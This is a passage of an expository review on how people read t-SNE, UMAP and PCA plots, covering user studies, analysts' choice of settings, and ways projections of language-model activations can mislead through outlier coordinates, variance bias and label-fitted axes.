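|---|---|---|
| UMAP | 1.15 | 0.19 to 2.11 |
| PaCMAP | 0.51 | −0.43 to 1.45 |
| TriMAP | 0.03 | −0.92 to 0.99 |
| PHATE | −0.92 | −1.97 to 0.13 |
| t-SNE | −2.61 | −3.83 to −1.40 |

Only the slopes for UMAP and t-SNE differ clearly from zero. If, for example, 60% of people recognised the least separated data with each method, these slopes imply that 83% would recognise the most separated data with UMAP and 10% would with t-SNE.

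A second measure of separation, based on the smallest distance between points in different clusters, gave slopes of 0.59 for UMAP and −0.78 for t-SNE. This measure runs from 1 to about 2.72, and across that range the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 2.8 for UMAP and fell by a factor of 3.8 for t-SNE, compared with 14 on the first measure. The direction of the effect is fairly robust, but its size depends a lot on how one measures separation.

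### Why separation hurt t-SNE

The three clusters that t-SNE turned into four groups in Lakshika's example were a curved band, a hemisphere and a pyramid. UMAP showed the same data as three distinct groups. In another example, t-SNE broke a star-shaped cluster into several small pieces. People who answered "different" therefore had good reason to, even though the data were the same.

t-SNE also drew the clusters too close together. Because it depends mostly on near neighbours, its gaps stay about the same as the clusters move apart, while those in the tour keep growing. UMAP's tight groups and wide gaps happen to look more like the tour when the clusters really are far apart. This could explain part of the difference between the two methods even in plots where t-SNE split nothing.

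The reverse can happen when clusters are close together. At the smallest separation between a curved cylinder, a cube and a blunted cone, two thirds of people recognised the data set in the t-SNE plot and nobody recognised it in the UMAP plot. Only a handful of people judged each plot, so these results mean little on their own, but they fit the idea that UMAP's wide gaps are misleading when the real gaps are narrow.

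### What "same data" measures

Participants in Lakshika's experiment could answer correctly without reading the clusters correctly. Someone who answered "same" every time would score 100% on the 15 trials in the analysis. Lakshika included four pairs with different data to discourage this, but left them out of the results. Those pairs could show whether people also answer "same" when the data are different. They may do so if UMAP draws most data with three clusters as three neat, separate groups. UMAP's rising score would then partly reflect how similar its plots look.

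An answer of "different" is just as hard to interpret, since a reader who correctly saw three clusters in a t-SNE plot might still have rejected the plot because two of them were too close together. The experiment therefore tests whether a plot gives the same overall impression as the tour, which is much stricter than testing whether it shows the right groups.

The results also include no PCA plots. With three clusters, a PCA plot would usually look much like one frame of the tour, so results for PCA plots would have shown how often people recognise a faithful picture. Without that baseline, we can't tell how many errors come from the projections and how many from the difficulty of comparing a still picture with a moving one.

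The confidence intervals are probably too narrow as well, because the model allows for differences between people but not between data sets. There were only 18 sets of cluster shapes, and the two examples above show that the choice of shapes can change which method does better.

### Many data sets, two readers

In *Empirical Guidance on Scatterplot and Dimension Reduction Technique Choices* (2013), Sedlmair, Munzner and Tory studied many data sets with few readers because a pilot with five people and six data sets had shown that the results depended strongly on the data and not on the reader. Two trained coders, one of them Sedlmair, each spent about 80 hours rating plots of 75 data sets, 31 real and 44 artificial.

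The researchers projected the data with PCA, a version of PCA that resists outliers, Glimmer and t-SNE. They showed each projection as a 2D scatterplot, a 3D scatterplot that the coders could rotate, and a matrix of 2D scatterplots, one for each pair of dimensions. The matrices could use more than three dimensions. The coders scored each class in each display from 1 (not separated at all) to 5 (nicely separated).

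The table shows the number of data sets, out of 75, for which each display was worth using. Sedlmair and colleagues called a display better only if it raised the score of at least one class by two points or more. The last column applies when an analyst can choose the best 2D plot from the four methods.

| Result | PCA | Robust PCA | Glimmer | t-SNE | Any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D was good enough | 43 | 36 | 47 | 49 | 63 |
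| Matrix was better | 18 | 17 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 3D was better still | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| No display showed any class | 10 | 5 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| The method did not run | 1 | 13 | 2 | 12 | 0 |

Trying another projection method was usually more useful than adding a dimension. Rotating 3D plots almost never helped, even for artificial data that the researchers had designed to suit them. Scatterplot matrices were most useful with PCA. In one real data set of industry indices, a plot of the first two directions did not separate the classes, but a plot of the second and third separated them reasonably well.

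"Good enough" means that the other displays added little and that at least one class was somewhat visible in some display. The 2D plot could still be inaccurate, with several classes overlapping completely.

t-SNE did best on the 24 data sets with entangled classes, which the researchers had built so that linear methods could not pull them apart. In one of these, it separated all 15 classes while the other three methods failed. On the real data, no method was clearly best. t-SNE gave excellent results for the olive oils, with a score of 5 for all three classes. On the well-known iris data, PCA scored 5 for all three species, while t-SNE scored only 2.5 for two of them.

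PCA also did better on the 16 data sets made of Gaussian clouds. Averaged over all their classes, the 2D scores were 3.33 for PCA and 2.69 for t-SNE, and PCA scored higher on 14 of the 16 data sets. The difference was larger with three clouds (3.98 and 3.08) than with five (2.94 and 2.45). A likely reason is that three centres always lie in a plane, so a 2D projection can preserve all the distances between them, while five centres generally need four dimensions.

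These scores don't measure how well a reader would find the clusters, because the coders saw each class in its own colour. They gave a class a 5 if its points were connected and didn't overlap another class, even if there was no empty space around it. Two classes that touch along a sharp border could both score well, but a reader of a grey plot would see one group. The coders also agreed more closely than most readers would, because they met several times a week to discuss the plots and changed earlier ratings when they revised their rules.

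### Reconciling the results for t-SNE

The lasso and tour experiments disagree about t-SNE less than they seem to, because readers can score well in the lasso experiment even when t-SNE splits a cluster. Suppose a data set has three clusters of equal size and t-SNE splits one of them in half, much as it did with Lakshika's curved band, hemisphere and pyramid. A reader who outlines all four groups as they appear would have a precision and recall of 83% by the lasso experiment's formulas. The average for t-SNE in that experiment was 85%, and scores about this high could occur even if every plot had a false gap and readers counted the wrong number of clusters. We don't know whether such splits were common in that experiment.

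The lasso experiment's outlining task also ignored the positions of the groups, so every outline can be perfect even if t-SNE shows the right clusters in the wrong arrangement. t-SNE's weakness appeared only when Xia and colleagues asked about distance and density. In the tour experiment, a wrong arrangement could lead people to answer "different" however clear the groups were. Ventocilla and Riveiro found that t-SNE gave the most accurate counts, which fits this pattern because a count doesn't depend on positions either.

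The studies also differed in their data and settings. t-SNE has its strongest guarantees for round clusters, and Lakshika deliberately used spirals, curved bands and other shapes that aren't round. Xia and colleagues chose data with visible classes and tuned the settings.

Tuning may have improved t-SNE's results on one data set, which has 151 items in five classes. Xia and colleagues took it from the collection that Sedlmair and colleagues had used. In what appears to be the same data, or a close variant, Sedlmair and colleagues' coders gave the t-SNE plot an average score of 2.1, the lowest of the four methods. Yet t-SNE's precision in the outlining task varied little between data sets, so it can't have done very badly on this one. The students who tuned the settings had chosen a perplexity of 5 for it, a low value that suits a small data set. The two experiments scored the plots so differently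 that crediting tuning with the improvement is only a guess.

An analyst who sees four groups in a t-SNE plot can check whether a gap between them is false. Lee and colleagues link the plot to a tour, so that selecting points in one display highlights them in the other. If two of the groups stay joined in every frame of the tour, the gap between them is suspect. *Choosing Better NLDR Layouts by Evaluating the Model* (2025) also recommends tours for this check.

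The check works best in few dimensions. In p dimensions, a randomly chosen plane preserves on average 2/p of any squared distance. With p = 4, two round clusters whose centres are 10 standard deviations apart will typically be about 7 apart in a frame of the tour, which leaves an obvious gap. With p = 1,000, they will typically be about 0.4 apart and look like a single cloud. A tour that shows no gap is then very weak evidence that the gap in the t-SNE plot is false.

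## Which plots readers prefer and trust

In the experiments on reading plots, researchers mostly chose which plots people saw. In practice, an analyst can make dozens of plots of the same data by changing the method or its settings, and usually publishes one or two. Readers benefit if the analyst picks the most faithful plot, but the analyst can also pick a plot because it looks good.

In *Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections*, Doh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) define "visual interestingness" as a bias towards judging a projection more by qualities such as its aesthetics or how strongly it catches the eye than by how faithfully it represents the structure of the data. In their user study, this bias affected which projections practitioners preferred for analysis, and it was stronger when colours marked the class labels and when people had less time to look.

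Attractive plots are often faithful too. If the data contain distinct clusters, a plot that shows them clearly is both, so choosing it is no mistake. The bias does harm when the clearer plot is less faithful. Colour could plausibly make this worse because it lets people see at once whether a plot separates the classes, but doesn't show whether the classes are that far apart in the data. Someone skimming a paper full of coloured plots faces both of the conditions that strengthened the bias.

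### Choosing among eight plots

In *Predicting User Preferences of Dimensionality Reduction Embedding Quality*, Morariu, Bibal and colleagues (2023) gave people a better chance to judge faithfulness. They drew each data point as a thumbnail of its image, so viewers could notice when unlike images lay side by side. The 11 image collections included handwritten digits, faces and buildings. The plots came from seven methods, with ten settings each for t-SNE and UMAP. In each trial, a participant saw eight plots of one collection and divided 15 rating points among them, with at most four per plot. Participants could also mark a plot as bad. They had no time limit, and 47 of the 54 had some prior knowledge of dimensionality reduction.

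People liked UMAP plots most, followed by t-SNE, then Isomap, then PCA and multidimensional scaling. Random projection and spectral embedding, which takes positions from the eigenvectors of a neighbour graph, came last. But some UMAP settings produced plots that almost nobody liked. Morariu and colleagues point out that image collections put linear methods such as PCA at a disadvantage, so the ranking may not hold for other data.

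On average, 18.5% of the ratings went against the majority, from 11% for photographs of objects to 24% for buildings in Oxford. The 3,713 judgments give about 13,000 comparisons over 2,268 pairs of plots, or about six per pair. If six people choose at random, they split three to three only about 31% of the time, and on average about a third of them end up in the minority. People therefore agreed clearly more than chance would produce, but Morariu and colleagues make the agreement look better than it was by comparing the 18.5% with a worst case of 50% instead of a third.

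To find out what drove these preferences, Morariu and colleagues trained models to predict them from measures of plot quality. Some measures capture features of the plot alone, such as how sparse or stringy the points look or how well the classes separate. Others compare the plot with the data, for example by calculating the share of its neighbours that each point keeps. The researchers tested each model on a collection left out of its training.

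A model that sorted good plots from bad ones scored the good plot higher in about 90% of good–bad pairs. For methods it had not seen in training, this fell to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Predicting which of two plots people would prefer was harder. The best model was right 70% of the time, or 78% for pairs on which at least 80% of people agreed. Because people disagreed, even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would have been right only 81.5% of the time.

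Leaving out the measures that compare a plot with the data made the models only about 2% worse at predicting preferences. Morariu and colleagues conclude that people pay more attention to how the points are arranged than to accuracy, even when they have thumbnails. The small drop is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because plots with clear groups often keep neighbours together too, so the models can use one kind of measure in place of the other. Some participants did check the content, and one complained that a plot of faces was "clustered by people, not emotions".

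Morariu and colleagues are confident that participants would have noticed if any appealing plot was wrong, and they question whether a plot can show meaningful clusters that the data lack. Wattenberg and colleagues found clusters in plots of pure noise, so false clusters are possible, though noise has no content to make them meaningful. Thumbnails also expose some errors better than others. If a projection puts shoes among shirts, viewers will notice. But if it splits a continuous range of similar shoes into two tight groups, each group looks consistent, and viewers would have to notice that the shoes in one group resemble those in the other. None of the 11 collections was random noise, so the experiment couldn't test whether people would reject clusters in a plot of data that had none.

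Participants could also switch to a view with dots coloured by class. They spent only 4.1% of their time in this view but made about 17% of their rating decisions there. This suggests that people decide quickly when plots are coloured, although participants may have studied the thumbnails first. Doh and colleagues found that people were most prone to bias when they made quick decisions from coloured plots.

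### Why experts agree

Lewis, van der Maaten and de Sa (2012) had experts and novices judge the quality of projections while knowing little about the original data. According to *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts* (2017), the experts' judgments were consistent and the novices' were more random. But Ventocilla and Riveiro found no significant difference between experienced and novice users' estimates of the number of clusters.

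Both results can be true because the tasks differ. Counting separate groups requires ordinary eyesight and a rough idea of what a group is, while rating a plot requires a standard for what makes a plot good, which novices have to invent. One novice may prefer tight clumps, another an even spread of points, and another a smooth curve. Experts have seen many of the same examples and probably learned similar standards from them.

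The studies also measured different things. If three novices count 3, 5 and 7 clusters in a plot and three experts all count 5, both groups average 5. Comparing the averages would show no effect of expertise, even though the experts agree with each other much more closely than the novices do.

The experts could agree on a plot and still be wrong about it, because they had little information about the data and couldn't check whether the plot was faithful. Their agreement must have been based largely on a shared idea of how a good plot looks. If that idea includes wide gaps between groups, experts will consistently prefer plots that exaggerate separation.

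People can also judge the same scatterplot differently depending on which ones they have seen before. *Priming and Anchoring Effects in Visualization* reports this effect under certain circumstances, based on five studies of how people judge the separation of classes in scatterplots. The effect could influence analysts who look at plots from many settings, and readers who compare a new method's plots with those of its rivals.

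### How researchers choose and use plots

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, interviewed 12 people who regularly use projections. Eight had tuned the settings of t-SNE or UMAP by hand to get a plot that was easy to interpret or pleasing to look at, with well-separated classes or clusters. Four had done so without understanding what the settings do. The sample is too small to estimate how common such tuning is among analysts.

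People may trust a method because it is popular. Three of the 12 used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would criticise a less familiar choice, and another said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification". Jeon and colleagues also reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics (the use of interactive displays for data analysis). t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31, and 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method.

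Researchers in other fields favor different methods. For *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business and found that PCA was by far the most common method. In a wider count of citations in 21,249 papers from 20 subject areas, t-SNE, PCA and UMAP were the most cited methods overall, but within individual subject areas, UMAP reached the top three only in biology and medicine. Citations probably understate the use of PCA, because it is so old and familiar that many researchers use it without citing a source.

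Cashman and colleagues found that these papers rarely counted clusters, while 65% compared several groups and 48% interpreted regions or axes of the plot. The counting experiments therefore test a skill seldom used in such papers. Comparing groups often means judging how far apart they are, which people did badly when Xia and colleagues asked them to find the nearest cluster.

The researchers most often used a plot to confirm that their measurements could tell apart groups they already knew, and they took visible separation as evidence. For example, Pauliuc and colleagues (2020) tested 41 honey samples with an "electronic tongue", a set of electrical sensors. They took the separate groups in a PCA plot as confirmation that the device could identify which flower the honey came from. De Bodt and colleagues instead recommend taking hypotheses from a plot and testing them by other means. Cashman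 and colleagues suggest training a classifier on all the measurements, because a plot discards some of the information.

In some papers, especially in biology, researchers checked that a plot showed known structure before exploring it for new patterns. Cui and colleagues (2020) checked that a t-SNE plot of lung cells separated abnormal from normal tissue and one cell type from another. They then coloured the same plot by two proteins of interest to look for new patterns. The first step is a reasonable test of whether the plot shows the known groups, but it can't show whether a new split within one of those groups is real. Readers may trust a plot too much because it has passed the first test.

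Wanting a plot to confirm what they expect also gives researchers a reason to keep trying methods until one does. Nurani and colleagues (2021) wanted to distinguish species of turmeric by their chemistry. PCA did not clearly separate three of the species. They reported this in the text but did not show the plot, so the many readers who look only at the figures would miss it. They then used PLS-DA, which chooses its directions using the species labels, and it separated all three. Because PLS-DA is designed to separate labelled groups, its success is weaker evidence than a clear PCA plot would have been.

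Most researchers who try several settings probably leave no such trace in their papers. Cashman and colleagues found that papers usually named their software but not optional settings such as perplexity. They think most researchers used the defaults, but couldn't rule out that some picked the settings that best fitted their hypothesis.

### Trying twenty settings

Suppose a data set contains a single cluster, and each projection setting has a 5% chance of producing a plot that falsely splits it in two. If an analyst tries 20 settings and the results are independent, the chance that at least one plot shows a false split is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

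An analyst who picks one of the 20 plots at random will publish a false split 5% of the time, compared with 64% for one who always picks the plot with the clearest groups. Readers who correctly count two groups in a falsely split plot will be wrong about the data, however skilled they are.

In practice, results from different settings aren't independent, because every plot uses the same data and similar settings tend to give similar plots. A t-SNE plot at a perplexity of 30 will usually look much like one at 35. If the 20 settings fell into five sets of four, with identical results within each set, the chance of at least one false split would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If all 20 settings always gave the same result, it would be 5%. Random starts raise the chance, because the same settings can then produce different plots, which gives the analyst more to choose from.

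When results at different settings are dependent, a false split is less likely to appear but more convincing when it does. In all three versions of the example, an average of one plot in 20 shows the split, so if fewer data sets produce one, it must appear in more plots for each of those data sets. An analyst who finds a false split will see it, on average, in 1.6 of the 20 plots if the settings are independent, 4.4 if they fall into five sets, and all 20 if they always agree. A split that appears at several similar settings may therefore look robust and still be false.

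The 64% isn't an upper limit either, because some settings are riskier than others. If one of the 20 settings always splits the cluster and the rest never do, the average risk is still 5%, but an analyst who tries them all is certain to see the split. Very low perplexities may come close to always splitting the cluster, since t-SNE readily broke up noise at a perplexity of 2.

Jeon (2025), in *Dimensionality Reduction Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)*, finds that choosing plots by the usual label-based scores instead of by eye amplifies the preference for separated clusters. Scores that compare the plot with the original data are a better choice, but *Necessary but not Sufficient* (2025) argues that these scores can rule out bad plots without establishing that a plot is faithful.

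Plotting a fresh sample at the same setting is a stronger check. If the first split came from chance irregularities in the sample, the new plot has only the original 5% chance of showing a split. A setting that splits every data set would pass this check, so the analyst should also try it on simulated data without clusters.

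## Plots of model activations and where they mislead

Researchers who study neural networks face the same choices of method and settings as other analysts, and for years they seldom discussed the risks. In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) reviewed 52 papers from 2010 to 2022 that presented interactive visual tools for machine learning. Sixteen (30.8%) used t-SNE or a similar method, and 12 (23.1%) used methods such as PCA, UMAP or multidimensional scaling. Only two papers seemed to acknowledge that such plots can mislead, and both had deliberately avoided using them.

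Those counts are now out of date, and recent papers on language models vary much more in how they use plots. Some present a plot as confirmation of a finding, others only as an illustration, not as proof.

### A t-SNE plot as confirmation

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested whether a linear probe can tell true answers from false ones using a model's activations. The study used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four data sets of 400 items each, about half true and half false. Aiersilan trained a probe at every layer on 70% of the items and tested it on another 20%. At the best layer, the probe ranked a random true answer above a random false one 90.4% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the data.

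The paper then shows t-SNE plots for two of the models at the layer where a probe did best. The data come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers. True and false answers form two distinct groups. Aiersilan writes that the plot confirms a genuine geometric separation, "not an artifact of the linear classifier".

The t-SNE plot is some evidence that the two groups differ, because t-SNE never uses the labels and so can't overfit them, and the two colours are unlikely to land in different places by chance. The test on held-out items addresses the worry about artifacts more directly. With about 4,000 coordinates, a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling of the 280 training items, so only its score on new items counts, and that score was high. The plot mainly adds the impression of a gap, which t-SNE can draw even when the data are barely clustered. The PCA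 plots in the paper's appendix, which Aiersilan also describes as clearly separated, are better evidence that the gap is real.

In another appendix, Aiersilan chose which layer to plot without using a probe, by finding where the distance between the centres of the two classes was largest relative to their spread. In six of the 12 combinations of model and data set, this ratio peaked at the input to the first layer. At that stage an answer's point depends only on its last token (a word or piece of a word), so it can't represent whether the answer is true. The plots for these six show either overlapping clouds or differences that Aiersilan attributes to wording.

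The probes did best much deeper in the models, so the overlap is not evidence against them. But the paper's conclusion cites this kind of geometric measurement as support for the probes, even though in half the cases the measurement pointed to a stage with almost no information about truth.

It is also unclear how much of the probes' success comes from wording. The paper compares them with several other detectors, but not with a classifier trained on the words alone. In one data set, language models wrote the false answers, which may differ from the true ones in style. Another data set has 400 items but is built from 78 facts with one true and one false item each, which gives only 156. It must therefore reuse facts, and a random split probably puts the same fact in both the training and the test data. A near-perfect score on that set is weak evidence that the probes generalize.

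### A PCA plot as description

*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) treats a similar plot very differently. Lee gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 85 statements based on 17 philosophical cases. They included contradictions (a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle), paradoxes ("This sentence is false") and coherent controls. Lee recorded the activations just before the model answered and made PCA plots at four depths.

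At layer 12, the first two components held 94.3% of the variance, but the plot mostly showed how long each activation vector was. Lee found a correlation of 0.99995 between the first component and vector length. After Lee scaled all the vectors to the same length, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92.2% to 26.1%.

The four kinds of statement did not form four stable clusters at any of the depths, and Lee drew no statistics from the plots. The evidence came from linear probes, which distinguished coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 at layer 18, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Lee kept all five versions of each case together, so no case appeared in both the training and test data. Classifiers based on the statements' length or wording reached at most 0.54. Lee also shuffled the labels 1,999 times to estimate how often chance would do as well,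 and the probability was 0.0175 after correction for the 35 depths tested.

Lee points out that the information was there even though the clusters were missing. In a caption, Long and colleagues drew the opposite inference from a similar overlap. Lee acknowledges that the probe might detect some trait of the controls other than coherence, since every coherent statement was a control that Lee had written as a counterpart to a problem case. Lee's argument does not depend on how readers see the plots.

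For *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) wrote 653 messages about emotional distress in six framings, such as a clinical record or a request for guidance, and compared how seven models responded. The framings overlapped heavily in their PCA plots, but in two models the clinical records stood apart from most of the other framings. Bedoui and colleagues call the plots exploratory and warn against reading distinct categories into them.

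The clinical records may form a separate group only because they are written in third-person clinical prose. The sample record begins "Patient reports", while the samples of the other framings all contain "I've been feeling emotionally unsettled". A classifier that used only the words of the prompts scored 0.89 to 0.94, compared with 0.73 to 0.83 for probes on the activations. The probes' test was apparently harder, because it used a framing left out of their training, but wording clearly explains a lot.

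Bedoui and colleagues also subtracted from the models' activations a direction associated with over-interpreting the user's feelings. Several models then over-interpreted less often, though the effect partly reversed when the researchers subtracted more of the direction. Unlike a plot, this experiment provides modest evidence that the direction affects behaviour.

### A few very large coordinates

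Lee didn't trace the differences in vector length to particular coordinates, but research on other models suggests a likely source. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four earlier language models whose activations have 768 coordinates. They measured the cosine similarity between the activations of random pairs of tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

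Timkey and van Schijndel found that between one and five coordinates, which they call "rogue dimensions", dominated the similarity between activations in the late layers of all four models they tested. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed 99% or more of the average similarity. When they removed one coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variation in the old ones, so different pairs now counted as similar. They reached similar conclusions using Euclidean (straight-line) distance.

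The models themselves depended on these coordinates much less. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero, the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. The coordinates mostly responded to full stops and to the first position in the text.

A single coordinate with a large variance could dominate a PCA plot. The ordinary coordinates in XLNet's last layer have a standard deviation of about 0.77, so 767 of them have a total variance of about 455. If the remaining coordinate had a standard deviation of 30, its variance would be 900, or about two thirds of the total, and the first principal component would be almost the same as that coordinate. If the coordinate is high for full stops and low for other tokens, the plot will show two real clusters, one of full stops and one of other tokens.

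A large average doesn't distort the plot, because PCA subtracts it. The largest coordinate in that layer averages 180, but only its variation affects the plot. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives them all the same variance. Of the corrections that Timkey and van Schijndel tried, this one brought the models' similarities closest to human judgments of which words are alike.

Later work found the same pattern in newer and larger models. According to *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun and colleagues, 2024), as summarised in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), extreme values appear at a few fixed coordinates, mostly for the first token of a text or for tokens that separate parts of it. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters and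 found that the first token's vector can lengthen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the early layers, then stay long through the middle of the model.

They also proved that such a vector forces most of the variation into one direction. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The strongest direction then accounts for at least

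(M + αR) / (M + R)

of the total, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. Take a text of 100 tokens in which the first vector has length 100 and the others have length 1. Even with α = 0, the share is 10,000/10,099, or 99%. The formula applies to data from which nobody has subtracted the average, but subtracting it makes little difference here. On a plot 1,000 pixels wide, the other 99 tokens would fit into a strip about 20 pixels across.

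To test the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed one component's contribution to the first token in the first layer of LLaMA 3 8B. The first token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, and the variation was no longer concentrated in a single direction.

Analysts can leave out the first token, and many plots already do because they show only one token per text. But that isn't always enough. Lee plotted only the last token of each prompt, and length still dominated at layer 12.

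### Outliers that squeeze everything else

In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) plotted activations from GPT-2 and LLaMA on passages from old books. To keep large vectors from distorting the plots, they set UMAP to compare only the vectors' directions and usually left out the first token. Even so, in three of the six UMAP plots of LLaMA they show, a few distant points pushed the rest into a smaller area, and in one of these the main cloud shrank to a small patch.

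Ning and colleagues searched 15 of their 64 texts for the points responsible and found some in two. One text had a single outlier, the full stop after a recipe's title. The other had 137, nearly all of them the same vertical-bar symbol, in the output of a single layer. The full stop and the symbols landed on practically the same spot in the plot, so a reader would have seen one small cluster. The symbols did belong together, with cosine similarities of around 0.9, but the similarity between the full stop and one of the symbols was only about 0.08, meaning their vectors were almost at right angles.

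In Bergam and colleagues' experiments, UMAP tended to place outliers inside existing clusters, but here it placed them far away and on top of each other. A UMAP plot may therefore show an outlier too close to the clusters or too far from them.

When Ning and colleagues fitted UMAP to 100,000 activations, many plots had no outliers, but with 500,000 nearly every plot had extreme ones. They spent a day adjusting the settings but could not eliminate the outliers. Zooming in on the main cloud recovers the detail that the outliers obscure, but readers of a printed figure can't do that.

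### Easy features take up more room

PCA favours the features that vary most, which may not be the ones that matter most to the model. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the right answer is known. Researchers trained a small network to answer two yes-or-no questions about a string of binary inputs. One answer was a simple linear function of the inputs, and the other was highly nonlinear. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new inputs.

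In the layer just before the output, the answer to the network's easy task accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the answer to its hard task for about 5%. The network used linear classification to read both answers from this layer, so it relied on them equally. But the plot of the top principal components showed clear clusters for the easy answer and no visible trace of the hard one, so a reader would conclude that the network had learned only the easy task.

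Lampinen and colleagues give two reasons for the imbalance. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more of the variance. The gap narrowed when they trained the network on the hard question first. A nonlinear feature can also be computed in several ways, which spreads its variance over more directions.

Adding easy features makes a hard feature more difficult to see in a plot of the first principal components. In the original experiments, reported in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the hard feature was whether a sum was odd or even. It appeared only in the fourth principal component when there were two easy features, and in the fifth or sixth when there were three or four. t-SNE generally made it easier to see, but with four easy features it would have been difficult to spot without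 the researchers' marks. A language model has far more than four features, so a plot of its first two components could leave out many that it uses.

In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), PCA plots of activations from language models doing arithmetic showed only broad clusters for the digits, while UMAP and t-SNE also showed finer layers within them, related to carrying. The paper takes PCA's failure to show these layers as a sign that the structure is nonlinear. But the first two components held only 9.76% and 8.22% of the variance, so the plot left out about 82%. The layers might be linear and appear in a later component, as the odd-or-even feature did.

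The paper also treats the agreement between t-SNE and UMAP as strong evidence that the finer structure belongs to the model. Agreement rules out a quirk of one program, but both methods start from each point's nearest neighbours and can exaggerate weak clusters, so they can easily produce the same mistake. The paper reports trustworthiness scores of 0.9953 for UMAP and 0.9907 for t-SNE. Trustworthiness falls when points that are close together in the plot are far apart in the data, but it hardly falls when a plot cuts a continuous group in two, because most of the neighbours within each half are still real neighbours.

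### Patterns that hold on one data set

A plot shows only the inputs that someone chose to run through the model, and that choice can change what a neuron appears to represent. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that produced the highest values of neuron 221, one of BERT's 768 output coordinates. Among questions from the website Quora, these were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with dates. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each data set suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings were unrelated.

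Bolukbasi and colleagues then repeated the exercise with random directions, which have no special role in the model. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set was the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction or a random draw. Both found a pattern for 20 of the 25 neurons (80%), 27 of the 33 random directions (82%) and 4 of the 29 random draws (14%).

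They trace this mainly to two properties of the activations. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to come from one neighbourhood and resemble each other. The data sets also occupy different regions, so the far end of the same direction falls in a different neighbourhood in each. An analyst who names the axis of a PCA plot after reading the sentences at its ends could be misled in the same way, because they would probably find a theme that might disappear with the next data set.

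Even a simplification that reproduces a model's behaviour can fail on new inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to close nested brackets correctly. These models find the matching bracket by comparing two kinds of vector, called keys and queries, each with 32 coordinates. Friedman and colleagues found the directions along which these vectors were largest on a sample of training sequences, then ran the model using only the top few.

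With four directions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on bracket structures from the training data. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably. The discarded directions therefore mattered mainly for unfamiliar inputs, and a two-dimensional plot discards even more. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps between the original and simplified versions of larger models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages.

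This is a particular problem for safety research, where people often want to predict what a model will do in untested situations. A plot may summarise every input in the sample well and still leave out what the model will use on other inputs.

### An axis fitted to the labels

Most of the projections described so far ignore the labels when they place the points, but some plots use the labels to choose an axis. For example, an analyst can subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones and plot every statement along that direction. Such directions are popular because they are easy to compute and can also be used to steer a model. In high dimensions, however, they can separate the two labeled groups even when the data are pure noise.

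Suppose we draw 100 points from one round cloud in 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and label 50 of them "true" and 50 "false" at random. In any one coordinate, the averages of the two groups differ only slightly, typically by √(2/50) = 0.2. But there are 4,096 coordinates, and the small differences add up. The distance between the two averages is about

√(4,096 × 0.2²) = 12.8

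If we project the points onto the line through the two averages, the centres of the groups are 12.8 apart, while the standard deviation within each group is still about 1. The plot therefore shows two tight clusters with a wide gap between them, although the data contain no clusters and the labels are meaningless.

New points from the same cloud don't show this separation. The original groups sit at about +6.4 and −6.4 on the axis, but new points land around 0, in the empty space between them, whatever their label. The axis adds up thousands of chance differences between the original 100 points, and new points don't share those differences.

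For n points in two equal groups and d dimensions, the false gap is about √(4d/n) standard deviations. In 4,096 dimensions, the gap is still 6.4 with 400 points and falls to 2 with about 4,100. Real activations are less extreme because they vary much more in some directions than in others. If all the variation were spread equally over 50 directions, 100 points would give a gap of about 1.4, and the groups would overlap. Real models usually fall between these cases, so we can't tell from the width of the gap alone how much of it is accidental.

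Readers can't correct for this error, because the plot does contain two groups. Adding an ordinary principal component as the second axis makes the plot more persuasive, since the two groups then look like separate clouds.

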